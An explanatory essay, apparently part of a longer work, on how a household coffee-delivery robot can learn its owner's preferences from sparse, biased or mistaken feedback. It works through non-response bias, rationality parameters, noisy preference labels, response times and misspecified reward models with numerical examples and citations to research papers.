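What a person wants can also change during a long silence without the robot detecting it. If the owner replaces the old laptop on the table with a new one, a robot that has heard nothing for a month may keep passing it with complete confidence.

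The robot needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty to notice such a change. Online conformal prediction provides one by putting a range around each prediction of the person's choice. The robot widens the range when her actual choice falls outside it and narrows it slightly when her choice falls inside. If each widening is nine times as large as each narrowing, the range settles at a width that misses about one choice in ten, whatever the robot's initial estimates.

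These adjustments depend on feedback, which an owner gives only some of the time. If she steps in mostly at awkward moments, the range will fit those moments and be too wide for the rest. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing each observation by the chance of having made it. An adjustment then counts five times if she had a 20% chance of responding at that moment, and twice if she had a 50% chance. On average, the robot makes the same adjustments as if she had responded every time. This works only if the robot knows those chances and none of them is zero.

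*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) tests ConformalDAgger, a method for intermittent feedback, on a robot that learned to wipe a whiteboard from a person who sometimes took control through a virtual-reality system. When the person kept wiping in straight lines, the robot's uncertainty stayed below the level at which it would ask for help. When the person switched to a zigzag, the uncertainty crossed that level about halfway through the plotted run, and the robot's requests eventually brought in about 35 time steps of human feedback. SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which do not calibrate their uncertainty to the person's current behaviour, did not detect the need for more feedback. LazyDAgger asked at about the same times as ConformalDAgger but not in every run, so it collected less data on the new pattern.

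This is encouraging for an owner whose wishes change, as long as she sometimes intervenes or answers. If she does neither, the robot gets no information about her choices, and its range stays the same.

### Answers that are missing for a reason

The most serious problem arises when the owner's preference affects whether she replies. Suppose she wants the careful route on 60 of 100 occasions, mostly when she is busy on the laptop, and the quick route on the other 40. She replies half the time when she wants the careful route and 90% of the time when she wants the quick one.

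| Route she wants | Occasions | Replies | Silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Quick | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Every reply is accurate, yet the answers favour the quick route by 36 to 30. Survey researchers call this non-response bias. With the usual stakes of 10 either way, a robot that judges by the answers will expect the quick route to be worth about +0.9 per trip, when it is worth −2. Asking more questions will not help, because a thousand occasions would give 360 answers to 300, which is the same ratio.

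Methods that only count labels can turn this bias into near-certainty. If the robot can't tell the busy occasions from the others and treats each answer as a label on the quick route, Δ is 6. With C = 0.8, Advise's formula then gives a 99.98% probability that the quick route is right. The formula treats her 30 requests for the careful route as mistakes, although they accurately reported what she wanted at the time.

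If the robot knew the two response rates, it could correct the count by dividing 30 by 0.5 and 36 by 0.9, which recovers the true 60 and 40. It could also treat each silence as evidence of what she wants. Of the 34 silences, 30 come from occasions when she wanted the careful route, so the robot should take that route when she doesn't reply. In the original laptop example, silence left the robot's belief unchanged and it went ahead, a policy that is harmful here.

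The robot does not see these rates, however, because it never learns what she wanted when she stayed silent. From 30 careful answers, 36 quick ones and 34 silences, it can conclude only that she wants the careful route on between 30% and 64% of occasions. To narrow this range, it needs information about the silent occasions. If it can detect that she is on a call, it can estimate her preference separately for calls and for quiet moments, then weight each estimate by how often the situation occurs. This removes the bias if, within each situation, her chance of replying does not depend on which route she wants. The robot could also ask again later about a few of the questions she ignored, as survey organisations do with people who have not responded. If most of these late answers favoured the careful route, the robot would know that the earlier answers had understated how often she wants it.

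### Feedback that falls over time

Response rates also change while a person teaches. Griffith and colleagues mention earlier systems that included a parameter for people's tendency to give less feedback over time. Loftin and colleagues cite evidence of the same tendency and evidence that people respond more when the learner makes mistakes.

A teacher may give less feedback because the robot has improved, not because she is tired. If an owner objects to every mistake and says nothing otherwise, her objections will fall by nine-tenths when the robot goes from 20 mistakes per hundred deliveries to 2, even though she is paying as much attention as before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which the learner's current behaviour influenced whether people gave positive or negative feedback for a decision. A robot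 will therefore misread some responses if it treats each one as a judgment of a single action, regardless of how well it has been doing.

Teachers also sometimes change what their silence means. In the first of the volunteer studies by Loftin and colleagues, teachers kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions, but in 7% they began by mostly praising right actions and later responded to mistakes too. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first and then only some, at random. Early in that session, silence meant the dog had gone the wrong way, but later it could follow a correct move. Because the model assumes a fixed strategy, it would count some of those correct moves as mistakes.

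A robot could occasionally repeat a question its owner used to answer readily, to find out why she has gone quiet. If she still answers it, her silence about deliveries is more likely to mean she is satisfied. If she ignores it too, the robot has reason to think she is tired of answering, and it should not count her recent silence as approval.

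## Which answer errors average out

An owner who replies to the question about her laptop may give the wrong answer, so the robot might ask her again. If she is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. But if she repeats the same mistake every time, asking four more times interrupts her without making the result more reliable.

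In their 2011 model of office helpers, Rosenthal and colleagues assumed that a person asked the same question twice would give the same answer. This is reasonable for a question like "Which office is this?", because someone with a mistaken belief will probably repeat it. It is too pessimistic for a thumbs-up that the owner tapped in a hurry, because the owner may not make the same slip again.

Most people probably make both kinds of error. Suppose the owner always gets one question in ten wrong because she misunderstands it, and makes enough random slips on the others to bring her overall accuracy down to 80%. The majority of three answers is then right 86.9% of the time and the majority of five 89.0%, but no number of repeats can raise accuracy above 90%.

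### Close calls

Errors in the Boltzmann model are independent but more common when the options have similar rewards. In the earlier example with β = 0.22, the owner chose the better of two routes only 55% of the time when their rewards differed by 1. The robot would have to take the majority of about 160 answers to have a 90% chance of getting this comparison right.

The robot rarely needs to be that sure, because choosing the worse route would lose only 1. The errors also show how strong the owner's preference is. If she splits her answers 55 to 45, the robot can infer that she hardly cares which route it takes, whereas answers without mistakes would reveal only which route she preferred. Errors on close calls therefore average out slowly, but they usually matter little. They matter more if the routes only look alike because of a bad camera angle.

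### Trusting the answers too much

Even when errors are independent, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion if it expects too few of them. Suppose the owner answers the same question ten times, saying seven times that she does not mind and three times that she does. If the robot started with even odds and assumes an accuracy of η, the odds that she does not mind are now

odds = (η ÷ (1 − η))⁷⁻³

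If the robot assumes the owner's answers are 95% accurate, the odds that she doesn't mind are about 130,000 to 1. If it assumes 70%, they are about 30 to 1. If passing the laptop of an owner who minds were worth −1,000, the robot should take the short route only at odds above 100 to 1, so it would take that route if it assumed 95% accuracy but not if it assumed 70%.

Her answers suggest that 95% is too high, since someone that accurate would make three or more errors in ten only about 1% of the time. The robot could use such disagreements to lower its estimate of her accuracy. But if she misread the same video every time, the robot would conclude that she was almost always right.

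Underestimating accuracy does less harm here. Over ten answers, an owner who is 95% accurate gives, on average, nine more right answers than wrong ones. A robot that assumes the owner is only 70% accurate would still reach odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favor of the right answer.

In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested how wrong assumptions affect a simulated drone that searches for a moving target. A remote operator watches several cameras, sketches landmarks on a map and answers questions such as whether the target is north of the farm. With a simulated operator who was 90% accurate and answered 90% of questions, the drone caught the target in 82% of searches, compared with 63% without an operator.

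The researchers then paired each of five true operator accuracies, from 30% to 95%, with each of the same five values for the accuracy the drone assumed, and ran 50 searches per pair. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect overall, though the drone did slightly better on average when it underestimated the operator than when it overestimated them.

That is weak support for pessimism, but the test was unlikely to reveal much harm from overconfidence. With 50 searches per pair, a capture rate near 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The drone also had its own camera, and the target kept moving, so old answers soon stopped mattering. An owner's feelings about her laptop, by contrast, may stay the same for months, which gives a robot much longer to build up false confidence.

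In a study with 36 people, a simulated drone caught its target in 77.8% of searches when people only answered its questions, and in 97.2% when they could also volunteer information. It caught the target less than half the time without help. More accurate people tended to help it catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation in catch time. People answered 57% of the questions on average, and answering more of them made no clear difference.

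One participant deliberately gave the drone false information to steer it away from a town it kept returning to. Similarly, an owner who finds the robot's motor too noisy on one side of the table might falsely tell it that she minds coffee near her laptop, which is on that side. Asking her again would probably get the same answer, because she gave it deliberately.

### Estimating reliability for each interaction type

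Many robots use a single β for everything a person does. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated separate values of β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where a person chooses when to halt the robot. They gave a person a known reward function to pursue, collected her responses, and chose the β that made those responses most probable.

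Their proofs help explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits her answers as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. If she chooses a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is limited by

P(her choice) ≤ exp(−β × how much worse it is than the best option)

Suppose the owner mistakenly picks a route that is worse by 10. Under her true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 10% at β = 0.22 but only 1.2% at β = 0.44. Doubling β therefore makes a single mistake of this size count about eight times as heavily against the true reward function.

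In simulated navigation tasks, a robot with a fitted β learned much better than one with the default β of 1 when people's responses were very noisy. Setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate.

This is good advice for interpreting answers, but it can mislead a robot that is deciding whether to ask. In the laptop example, a robot that thought a 90%-accurate owner was only 60% accurate would value her reply at zero instead of 3, so it would never ask. Similarly, when Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were far more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, the default β led the robot to undervalue comparisons, and using the right β values to choose queries made a large difference.

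Demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were highly reliable overall, but less when they were not. An unreliable demonstrator can make many different movements that reveal little about what she wants, while the robot can leave such movements out of a comparison. This is a reason to doubt the general rule of collecting demonstrations first.

Fitting β cannot correct every bias. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, people who paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, and a robot given the exact bias often did much better. For example, an owner who is sure she never spills may guide the arm right past her laptop every time. A lower β makes the robot less certain of what she wants, but it does not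 account for her misjudging the risk.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and did not make learning from comparisons worse. It helped most when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons. But the researchers knew the right answers because they had told participants which reward function to pursue. Calibrating a coffee robot this way would require its owner to pretend to have particular feelings about her laptop, and she might make different mistakes while pretending.

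### Training on wrong answers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created simulated teachers with one fault each. One follows the Boltzmann model, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skips a comparison when neither movement is good enough, and a fourth calls two similar movements equal. A fifth, short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a movement. At the setting they tested, something that happens 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as the final step. An owner who judged this way might overlook a close pass by the laptop because the robot then set the cup down gently.

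The researchers used these teachers to train simulated robots to walk and handle objects. The robots still learned fairly efficiently from teachers who skipped questions or called options equal, and on a difficult walking task these teachers were more useful than one who gave a definite, correct answer to every question. Robots often performed poorly when teachers gave wrong answers. This further supports letting people answer "About Equal" or skip a question.

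Random errors at a rate of 10% may have done so much damage because a robot rarely asks exactly the same question twice, and a neural network can memorise individual wrong answers instead of averaging them out. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this problem in language models and warns that later training amplifies the errors. Errors are also more concentrated in ambiguous cases, where people disagree more.

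If every answer has the same known chance of being reversed, ε, a learner can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, gives a formula for language models that subtracts the expected effect of reversed preferences. For a simple count, the same idea gives

true share = (observed share − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

If the owner picks the careful route in 62% of her answers and her error rate, ε, is 20%, the corrected estimate is that she prefers it (0.62 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = 70% of the time. At ε = 50%, the divisor is zero and her answers carry no information about her preference. The correction also fails if she makes more mistakes about some routes than others.

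With enough data, even frequent errors on close calls may do little damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 comparisons with Boltzmann errors, which are most likely on close calls, and 33.6% of the answers were wrong. Performance followed the same trend as with perfect answers, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that the errors need more data to average out. An owner who answered ten questions a day would need about 82 years to make that many comparisons.

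### Errors with a pattern

More data may not help if a person keeps making mistakes about the same kinds of movement. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with RIME, a leading method that tries to detect and filter out wrong answers. Their scripted teachers got 10% to 40% of comparisons wrong. Depending on the test, errors were more common when two movements were similar, when the forces at the robot's joints differed greatly, or when the robot's current reward function gave the movements almost equal scores.

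In the last of these tests, the teacher got all the closest comparisons wrong. This is harsher than the Boltzmann model, in which accuracy on such comparisons falls only to 50%.

Some of these error patterns significantly impaired RIME, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. But the effect depended on the task. When a simulated walker learned from a teacher whose errors depended on joint forces, RIME performed better than it did with uniformly random errors.

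Patterned errors can be hard to filter out because they are consistent with one another. If the owner misjudges the gap to her laptop whenever the arm moves quickly, all her answers about fast movements may be wrong in the same way, and the robot could mistake this for a real preference. Li and colleagues also found similar patterns in the errors of language models acting as teachers, so replacing the owner with a model might not solve the problem.

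Few of these methods have been tested with real people. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on learning from preferences replaces human answers with a known reward function because of the cost. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also tests robustness with simulated answer errors, adapted from B-Pref to suit binary judgements.

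*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human answers about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. In its two datasets, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the task's official reward function. If each answer independently had a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of five would be right only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer, so collecting more answers would reduce accuracy.

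The paper treats these contradictions as noise. But people guessing at random would be wrong only about half the time, so some participants may have been judging something else, such as how smoothly the hand moved. In that case, the official reward function would be a poor measure of their accuracy. When the researchers added random errors to simulated preferences on another task, all the methods they tested performed worse as the error rate approached 50%.

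### Acting, asking or reading a sensor

Sometimes the robot can check a fact itself instead of relying on a person's answer. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that must work out why it failed at a task. If an object slipped, for example, the grip may have been too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, consult its force sensors or ask a person.

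A scripted person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Pathak and Krishna measure costs in retries. The right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. If the robot's own diagnosis has a probability p of being right, the expected costs are

acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

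The robot should therefore ask when p is below 0.588. This threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

An unhelpful answer, like silence in the laptop example, leaves the robot with its own judgement. If all the 20% of bad answers were wrong, the threshold would fall from 0.588 to 0.5. (This variation is not in the paper.)

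Consulting the sensors costs 0.5. If the robot's diagnosis is then right with probability s, the expected cost is

sensing = 0.5 + 11 − 10s

Qwen2.5-VL, one of six vision-language models in the study, correctly diagnosed 31% of slipping failures from camera images and 51% when it also received the force data as text. By these formulas, acting costs 7.9, sensing 6.4 and asking 5.5, so the robot should ask. If a question costs 6 instead of 3, the total cost of asking rises to 8.5 and sensing becomes the best choice. A coffee robot could check whether the cup has a lid before it interrupts its owner, although no sensor would measure how she feels about the risk.

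None of the models adjusted how often it asked to suit the cost of a question, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring a robot's accuracy on staged failures beforehand and using that figure in the rule. Questions still helped a great deal. Four models did no better on their own than always guessing the most common cause, but reached 70% to 81% accuracy when they asked.

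Those results depended on the wording of the answers. When the scripted person described what had happened instead of naming a cause from the robot's list, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another model's fell from 77% to 48%. The other two models lost much less. One model misinterpreted "only half of it is visible" as meaning that the instruction had used a name it did not recognise. The person's answer was right, but the robot might misinterpret it again if she repeated it. The robot's value of η should therefore include its own errors of interpretation.

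### What response times add

How long the owner takes to answer can also help the robot judge how strongly she prefers an option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough for her to choose. A larger difference in reward makes the evidence build up faster, so she tends to answer sooner. A more cautious person takes longer because she waits for more evidence, and everyone needs some time to take in the question.

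*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains that a simple version of this model gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model if the robot ignores response times. The table shows what the times add. Its units are arbitrary, and the person's caution is set to 1.

| Difference in reward | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
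| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The robot would need many answers to distinguish a difference of 2 from a difference of 4 by her choices alone, because she almost always picks the better option in both cases. But she takes about half as long when the difference is 4. If the robot records her choices as +1 or −1, it can estimate the difference by

reward difference = caution × average choice ÷ average decision time

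Recording response times takes no extra effort from the owner. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to study response times often have time stamps from which researchers can recover them.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence from real people, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount later. The response times held information about people's preferences that the choices alone did not, even though the drift-diffusion model was only an approximation. But these people made a familiar kind of choice on a computer, whereas an owner comparing two robot movements may spend most of her time watching the videos.

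*ResponseRank* (2025) uses faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences, but a slow answer might also mean that the owner was on the phone. The paper discusses other complications in the link between speed and strength of preference. Response times do not fix repeated errors either. If a bad camera angle makes the short route look safe, the owner may approve it immediately, and the robot will treat her mistake as a strong preference.

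### Choosing whom to ask

When several people could answer, the robot can compare their accuracy and the cost of interrupting them. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the robot already knows each teacher's β, while *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates β and includes the cost of each question. In the laptop example, suppose the owner is 90% accurate and costs 1 to interrupt, while her housemate is 70% accurate about her wishes and costs 0.2. If both always reply, then after subtracting the cost of interrupting them, asking the owner is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and asking the housemate is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot should ask the owner.

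A less reliable teacher can sometimes be more informative. Suppose the robot knows which of two routes is better but thinks the difference in reward is equally likely to be 1 or 4. A teacher with β = 5 would pick the better route at least 99% of the time in either case, so her answer would provide only about 0.003 bits of information about the difference. A teacher with β = 0.5 would pick it 62% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 4, so her answer would provide about 0.07 bits. This works only if her errors follow the Boltzmann model and both teachers judge by the same reward function. A housemate who doesn't care about the owner's laptop may accurately report his own preference, and the robot can't recover the owner's preference from his answer by adjusting β.

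For questions with a shared right answer, such as which cupboard the mugs belong in, the robot can estimate each person's accuracy from how often people agree. Suppose the owner agrees with her partner on 74% of yes-or-no questions and with a lodger on 66%, and the partner and lodger agree on 62%. If their errors are independent and each person is right more than half the time, the owner must be right 90% of the time, the partner 80% and the lodger 70%.

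Shared errors would make all three people seem more reliable than they are. If they all watch the same badly angled video of the cup passing the laptop, they may agree that the gap is wide when it isn't. The robot would then learn more by showing one of them the movement from another angle than by showing a fourth person the same video.

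## What a learned objective can be trusted to encode

After enough consistent answers, a robot will be almost certain why its owner objects to the short route. It calculates this confidence by comparing the reward functions it can represent, using a model of how she answers. If none of those functions captures her real reason, or if she answers differently from the model, the robot can be almost certain of the wrong reason. Even when one of the functions is correct, some differences between reward functions never affect her answers.

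### What no answer can reveal

In the Boltzmann model, β multiplies the reward. If two options differ in reward by 10 for an owner with β = 0.22, the owner picks the better one 90% of the time. The same is true if they differ by 20 for an owner with β = 0.11. Doubling every reward weight and halving β leaves every predicted answer the same, so a robot cannot tell these two owners apart, however many comparisons it asks them to make.

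The robot should choose the same route for both owners, because doubling the rewards does not change their order. But it may need to treat them differently when deciding whether to ask. At ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.9, the question about the laptop was worth 1.5 before its cost, and with doubled rewards it would be worth 3. If interrupting costs 2, the robot should ask only the second owner. Bıyık and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by limiting the overall size of the weights to 1. This fixes a scale for the reward function, but the robot still needs to see her trade a prompt coffee for an interruption, or the reverse, to learn how much one is worth compared with the other.

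Another ambiguity affects what the robot should do when its abilities change. Suppose it spills one cup in ten as it passes the laptop. The owner may count each spill as −200, or she may count each close pass as −20 whether or not anything spills. Both average −20 per pass, so she would reject the short route either way. If a new gripper cuts spills to one in a hundred, the short route is worth +8 if she counts spills but still −10 if she counts close passes, and the robot cannot tell from her earlier answers which she does.

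Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that, under the standard models of the person, a reward learned this way is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour once the consequences of actions change, even if the model of the person is perfect. A change in the starting position does not cause this problem.

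### Separating preferences from irrationality

The robot also has to decide which of its owner's actions reflect what she wants and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can never show which are which. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all her biases. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

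Suppose the owner usually moves her laptop before the coffee arrives but sometimes forgets. At least four explanations fit equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| A safe laptop | Sensibly, with lapses | Keep the cup away from it |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does, lapses included | Perfectly | Leave her to it |
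| A ruined laptop | With the first owner's planning reversed | Bring the cup closer |

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help here, where they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a plain description of that behaviour. The explanations in the second and third rows add only a few instructions to such a description, so they are close to the minimum length. The explanation in the fourth row is the first with the signs of both the reward and the planner reversed, so it is hardly any longer.

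The sensible explanation is probably longer than those in the second and third rows, because it has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. But the claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

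Asking questions has the same problem, because an answer is also behaviour. To believe an owner who says she minds, the robot must assume that she is right more often than wrong. The earlier example with the owner, her partner and a lodger relied on the same assumption, because their rates of agreement fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% as well as they fit 90%, 80% and 70%.

In practice, every robot in this field starts with such an assumption. For example, the Boltzmann model with a positive β rules out an owner who seeks the worst outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann do not object to such assumptions, which they call normative. They point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Their result shows that preferences cannot be learned from behaviour with no assumptions beyond simplicity, but it does not establish how accurate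 the assumptions have to be.

### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. In the worst case, a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can ruin what it infers about her preferences. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the robot tries to infer whether she prefers low or high numbers. She behaves exactly as the robot expects, except that if she prefers low numbers, she is also irresistibly drawn to a very narrow range around 1. The range can be so narrow that the robot's model almost matches her behaviour. But if the robot's only observation falls inside that range, it will conclude that she prefers high numbers.

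They prove that such a person could exist for any set of observations, as long as actions vary continuously. But they think she is unlikely to exist, because her quirk would have to fall exactly on the actions the robot happened to see.

Their optimistic result is a bound on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ k) × D

D is the divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts from her true reward function, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant k measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the best-fitting reward function, so that a reward function at distance x fits worse by at least k × x² ÷ 2. No prediction of her choices can fit better than her own choice probabilities, and the prediction from her true reward function fits worse than those by D. With plenty of data, the robot's estimate can therefore fit better than the true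 reward function by at most D, so the square of the estimate's error is at most 2D ÷ k.

Suppose two routes differ by 7.9 for the owner, and the robot, using β = 0.22, expects her to pick the better one 85% of the time. She actually does so 90% of the time. The robot infers a difference of 10, an error of 2.1, and the bound allows 2.2. If the robot expects 99% and she achieves 99.9%, D is smaller but the error is 10.5. Once she almost always picks the better route, a large change in her preference hardly affects her choices, so k is very small. (These figures are not in the paper.)

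The bound requires k to be above zero. Hong and colleagues explain that, intuitively, an action that has become less attractive as a reward parameter increases must not become attractive again as it increases further. They give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, and a household could violate it too. An owner who hardly cares about her laptop lets the cup pass, one who cares moderately makes the robot wait, and one who cares intensely puts the laptop in a drawer and lets the cup pass. A robot that sees only the cup passing could mistake the third owner for the first.

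In experiments with simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the robot's model of the person and stayed small when the model was nearly right. The simulated people underestimated how often they would slip off course, cared too much about immediate rewards, misjudged a spacecraft's engines or were still learning to fly it. The researchers also recorded ten people trying to land the spacecraft, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people. As they moved the robot's model step by step from near-perfect flying towards the imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate.

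This is encouraging evidence that better models of people lead to better rewards. But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the robot knew what that number meant. The experiments tested the effect of a wrong model of how people act, but not whether the robot had the right list of things people might care about.

### When a small error is too much

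Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model are harmless whatever the true reward function is. The Boltzmann model does fairly well by this standard. If the robot has unlimited data and only β is wrong, it still ranks every course of action correctly, because a wrong β just rescales the inferred reward. An overestimated β did harm in the previous section, but there the robot had only a few answers. The result also requires β to be the same in every situation, so if the owner is less reliable during calls, the robot may get the ranking wrong.

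The robot can still identify the best course of action when the owner makes some mistakes, as long as her most common choice in each situation is the right one. An owner who misreads the same video every time does not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate find that if the robot assumes she never makes mistakes, its model cannot withstand any error.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which describes how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, or to a wrong belief about the consequences of actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors in these can do a great deal of harm, although the 2022 paper had presumed they would do little. They measure error on a scale from 0, where the learned reward ranks all courses of action correctly, to 1, where it can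 reverse the ranking. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the point at which the learned and true reward functions are nearly unrelated.

A contrived reward function shows how this can happen. Suppose the owner's reward function gives 990 when the cup arrives beside her laptop and takes away 1,000 one step later. If a reward counts 99% as much after one step, the two cancel. If it counts 98% as much, the total is +10, as much as a prompt coffee, and changing the amounts to 99,000 and 100,000 would make the total +1,000. However small the gap between the two discount rates, some reward function of this kind makes the difference in total reward large enough to matter.

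No real owner is likely to feel this way, and a robot that only considers a few sensible features would never infer it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, but warn that the true one must still be among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (later in 2024) repeats the negative results for wrong assumptions about discount rates and the consequences of actions, and describes them as likely to apply to most models of behaviour. The choice is therefore still between a broad set of reward functions without guarantees and a narrow set that may leave out the true one.

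Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight change in the observed behaviour can reverse the learned ranking. If two routes differ by only 0.1 for the owner and β = 0.22, she picks the better one 50.5% of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would pick that same route 49.5% of the time, so a small sampling error can reverse the learned preference. The error matters little if the difference really is 0.1. But β and the size of the rewards are interchangeable, so near-random answers could also come from an owner who cares a great deal and judges these videos badly.

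The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters and assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be far apart by this measure yet rank everything identically, or close together yet rank everything in opposite orders. They also doubt that a single best fit is realistic. For a coffee robot with a short list of features and varied questions, the optimistic bound is probably more relevant if the list includes what the owner cares about.

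### The tilted cup

Suppose the owner does not mind coffee near her laptop but hates to see a cup tilt. The robot's arm has to stretch to reach the corner of the table where the laptop sits, and the cup tips slightly whenever the arm stretches. Every tilted cup she has seen was therefore near the laptop, and every level one was far from it. The robot has a feature for distance from the laptop but none for tilt.

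The robot starts out 40% sure that she minds the laptop and assumes that she is 90% accurate. Each time she rejects the short route, it multiplies the odds that she minds the laptop by nine. It is 86% sure after one rejection, 99.8% sure after three and 99.997% sure after five. A prompt coffee is worth 10 to her and a tilted cup −20. The robot's predictions compare with her actual views as follows.

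| Cup on a prompt route | Has she seen it? | Robot's estimate | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, far from the laptop | Yes | +10 | +10 |
| Tilted, near the laptop | Yes | −10 | −10 |
| Level, near the laptop | No | −10 | +10 |
| Tilted, far from the laptop | No | +10 | −10 |

More questions about the first two cups would only make the robot more confident. If it held back some of her answers to test its predictions, it would pass the test, because those answers would come from the same two rows.

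Adding tilt to the robot's list of features would keep it uncertain about which reason is right. If it considered the two reasons equally likely at the start, it would still do so after five rejections. It would then have reason to ask her to choose between a level cup near the laptop and a tilted one far from it, since her answer, at 90% accuracy, would yield 0.53 bits of information. Without the tilt feature, the robot has only about 0.0004 bits of uncertainty left, so any reasonable cost of asking will stop it from asking this question.

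The optimistic bound does not protect the robot either. With both features on the list and only the first two cups in the data, the robot could move weight from tilt to the laptop without fitting her answers any worse, so k is zero in that direction. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

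Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of mistake in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward functions on comparisons and found some that predicted new comparisons well but led to poor behaviour when a robot optimised them. Irrelevant features that happened to vary with the relevant ones made this more likely, as did wrong answers and missing information about the situation. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it leads the robot into situations unlike those in its training data. A robot looking for the fastest route that stays far from the laptop may well find one that tilts the cup.

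Some recent methods, such as the separate β for each feature that Merker and colleagues introduced in 2026, help a robot choose between reasons it can represent. If the right reason is not among them, the robot needs some sign that its list is incomplete.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot normally infers which of its reward functions best explains what a person did. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot also estimate how well even the best one explains the person's behavior, and learn less from the input when the fit is poor.

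Suppose the owner starts to work on the sofa, where the robot sometimes has to stretch although the laptop is far away. She rejects four of the next ten deliveries. The robot had predicted about one rejection, with a 1.3% chance of four or more. The best-fitting β for these answers is about 0.04 instead of 0.22, so the robot should stop treating her answers as precise evidence about the laptop.

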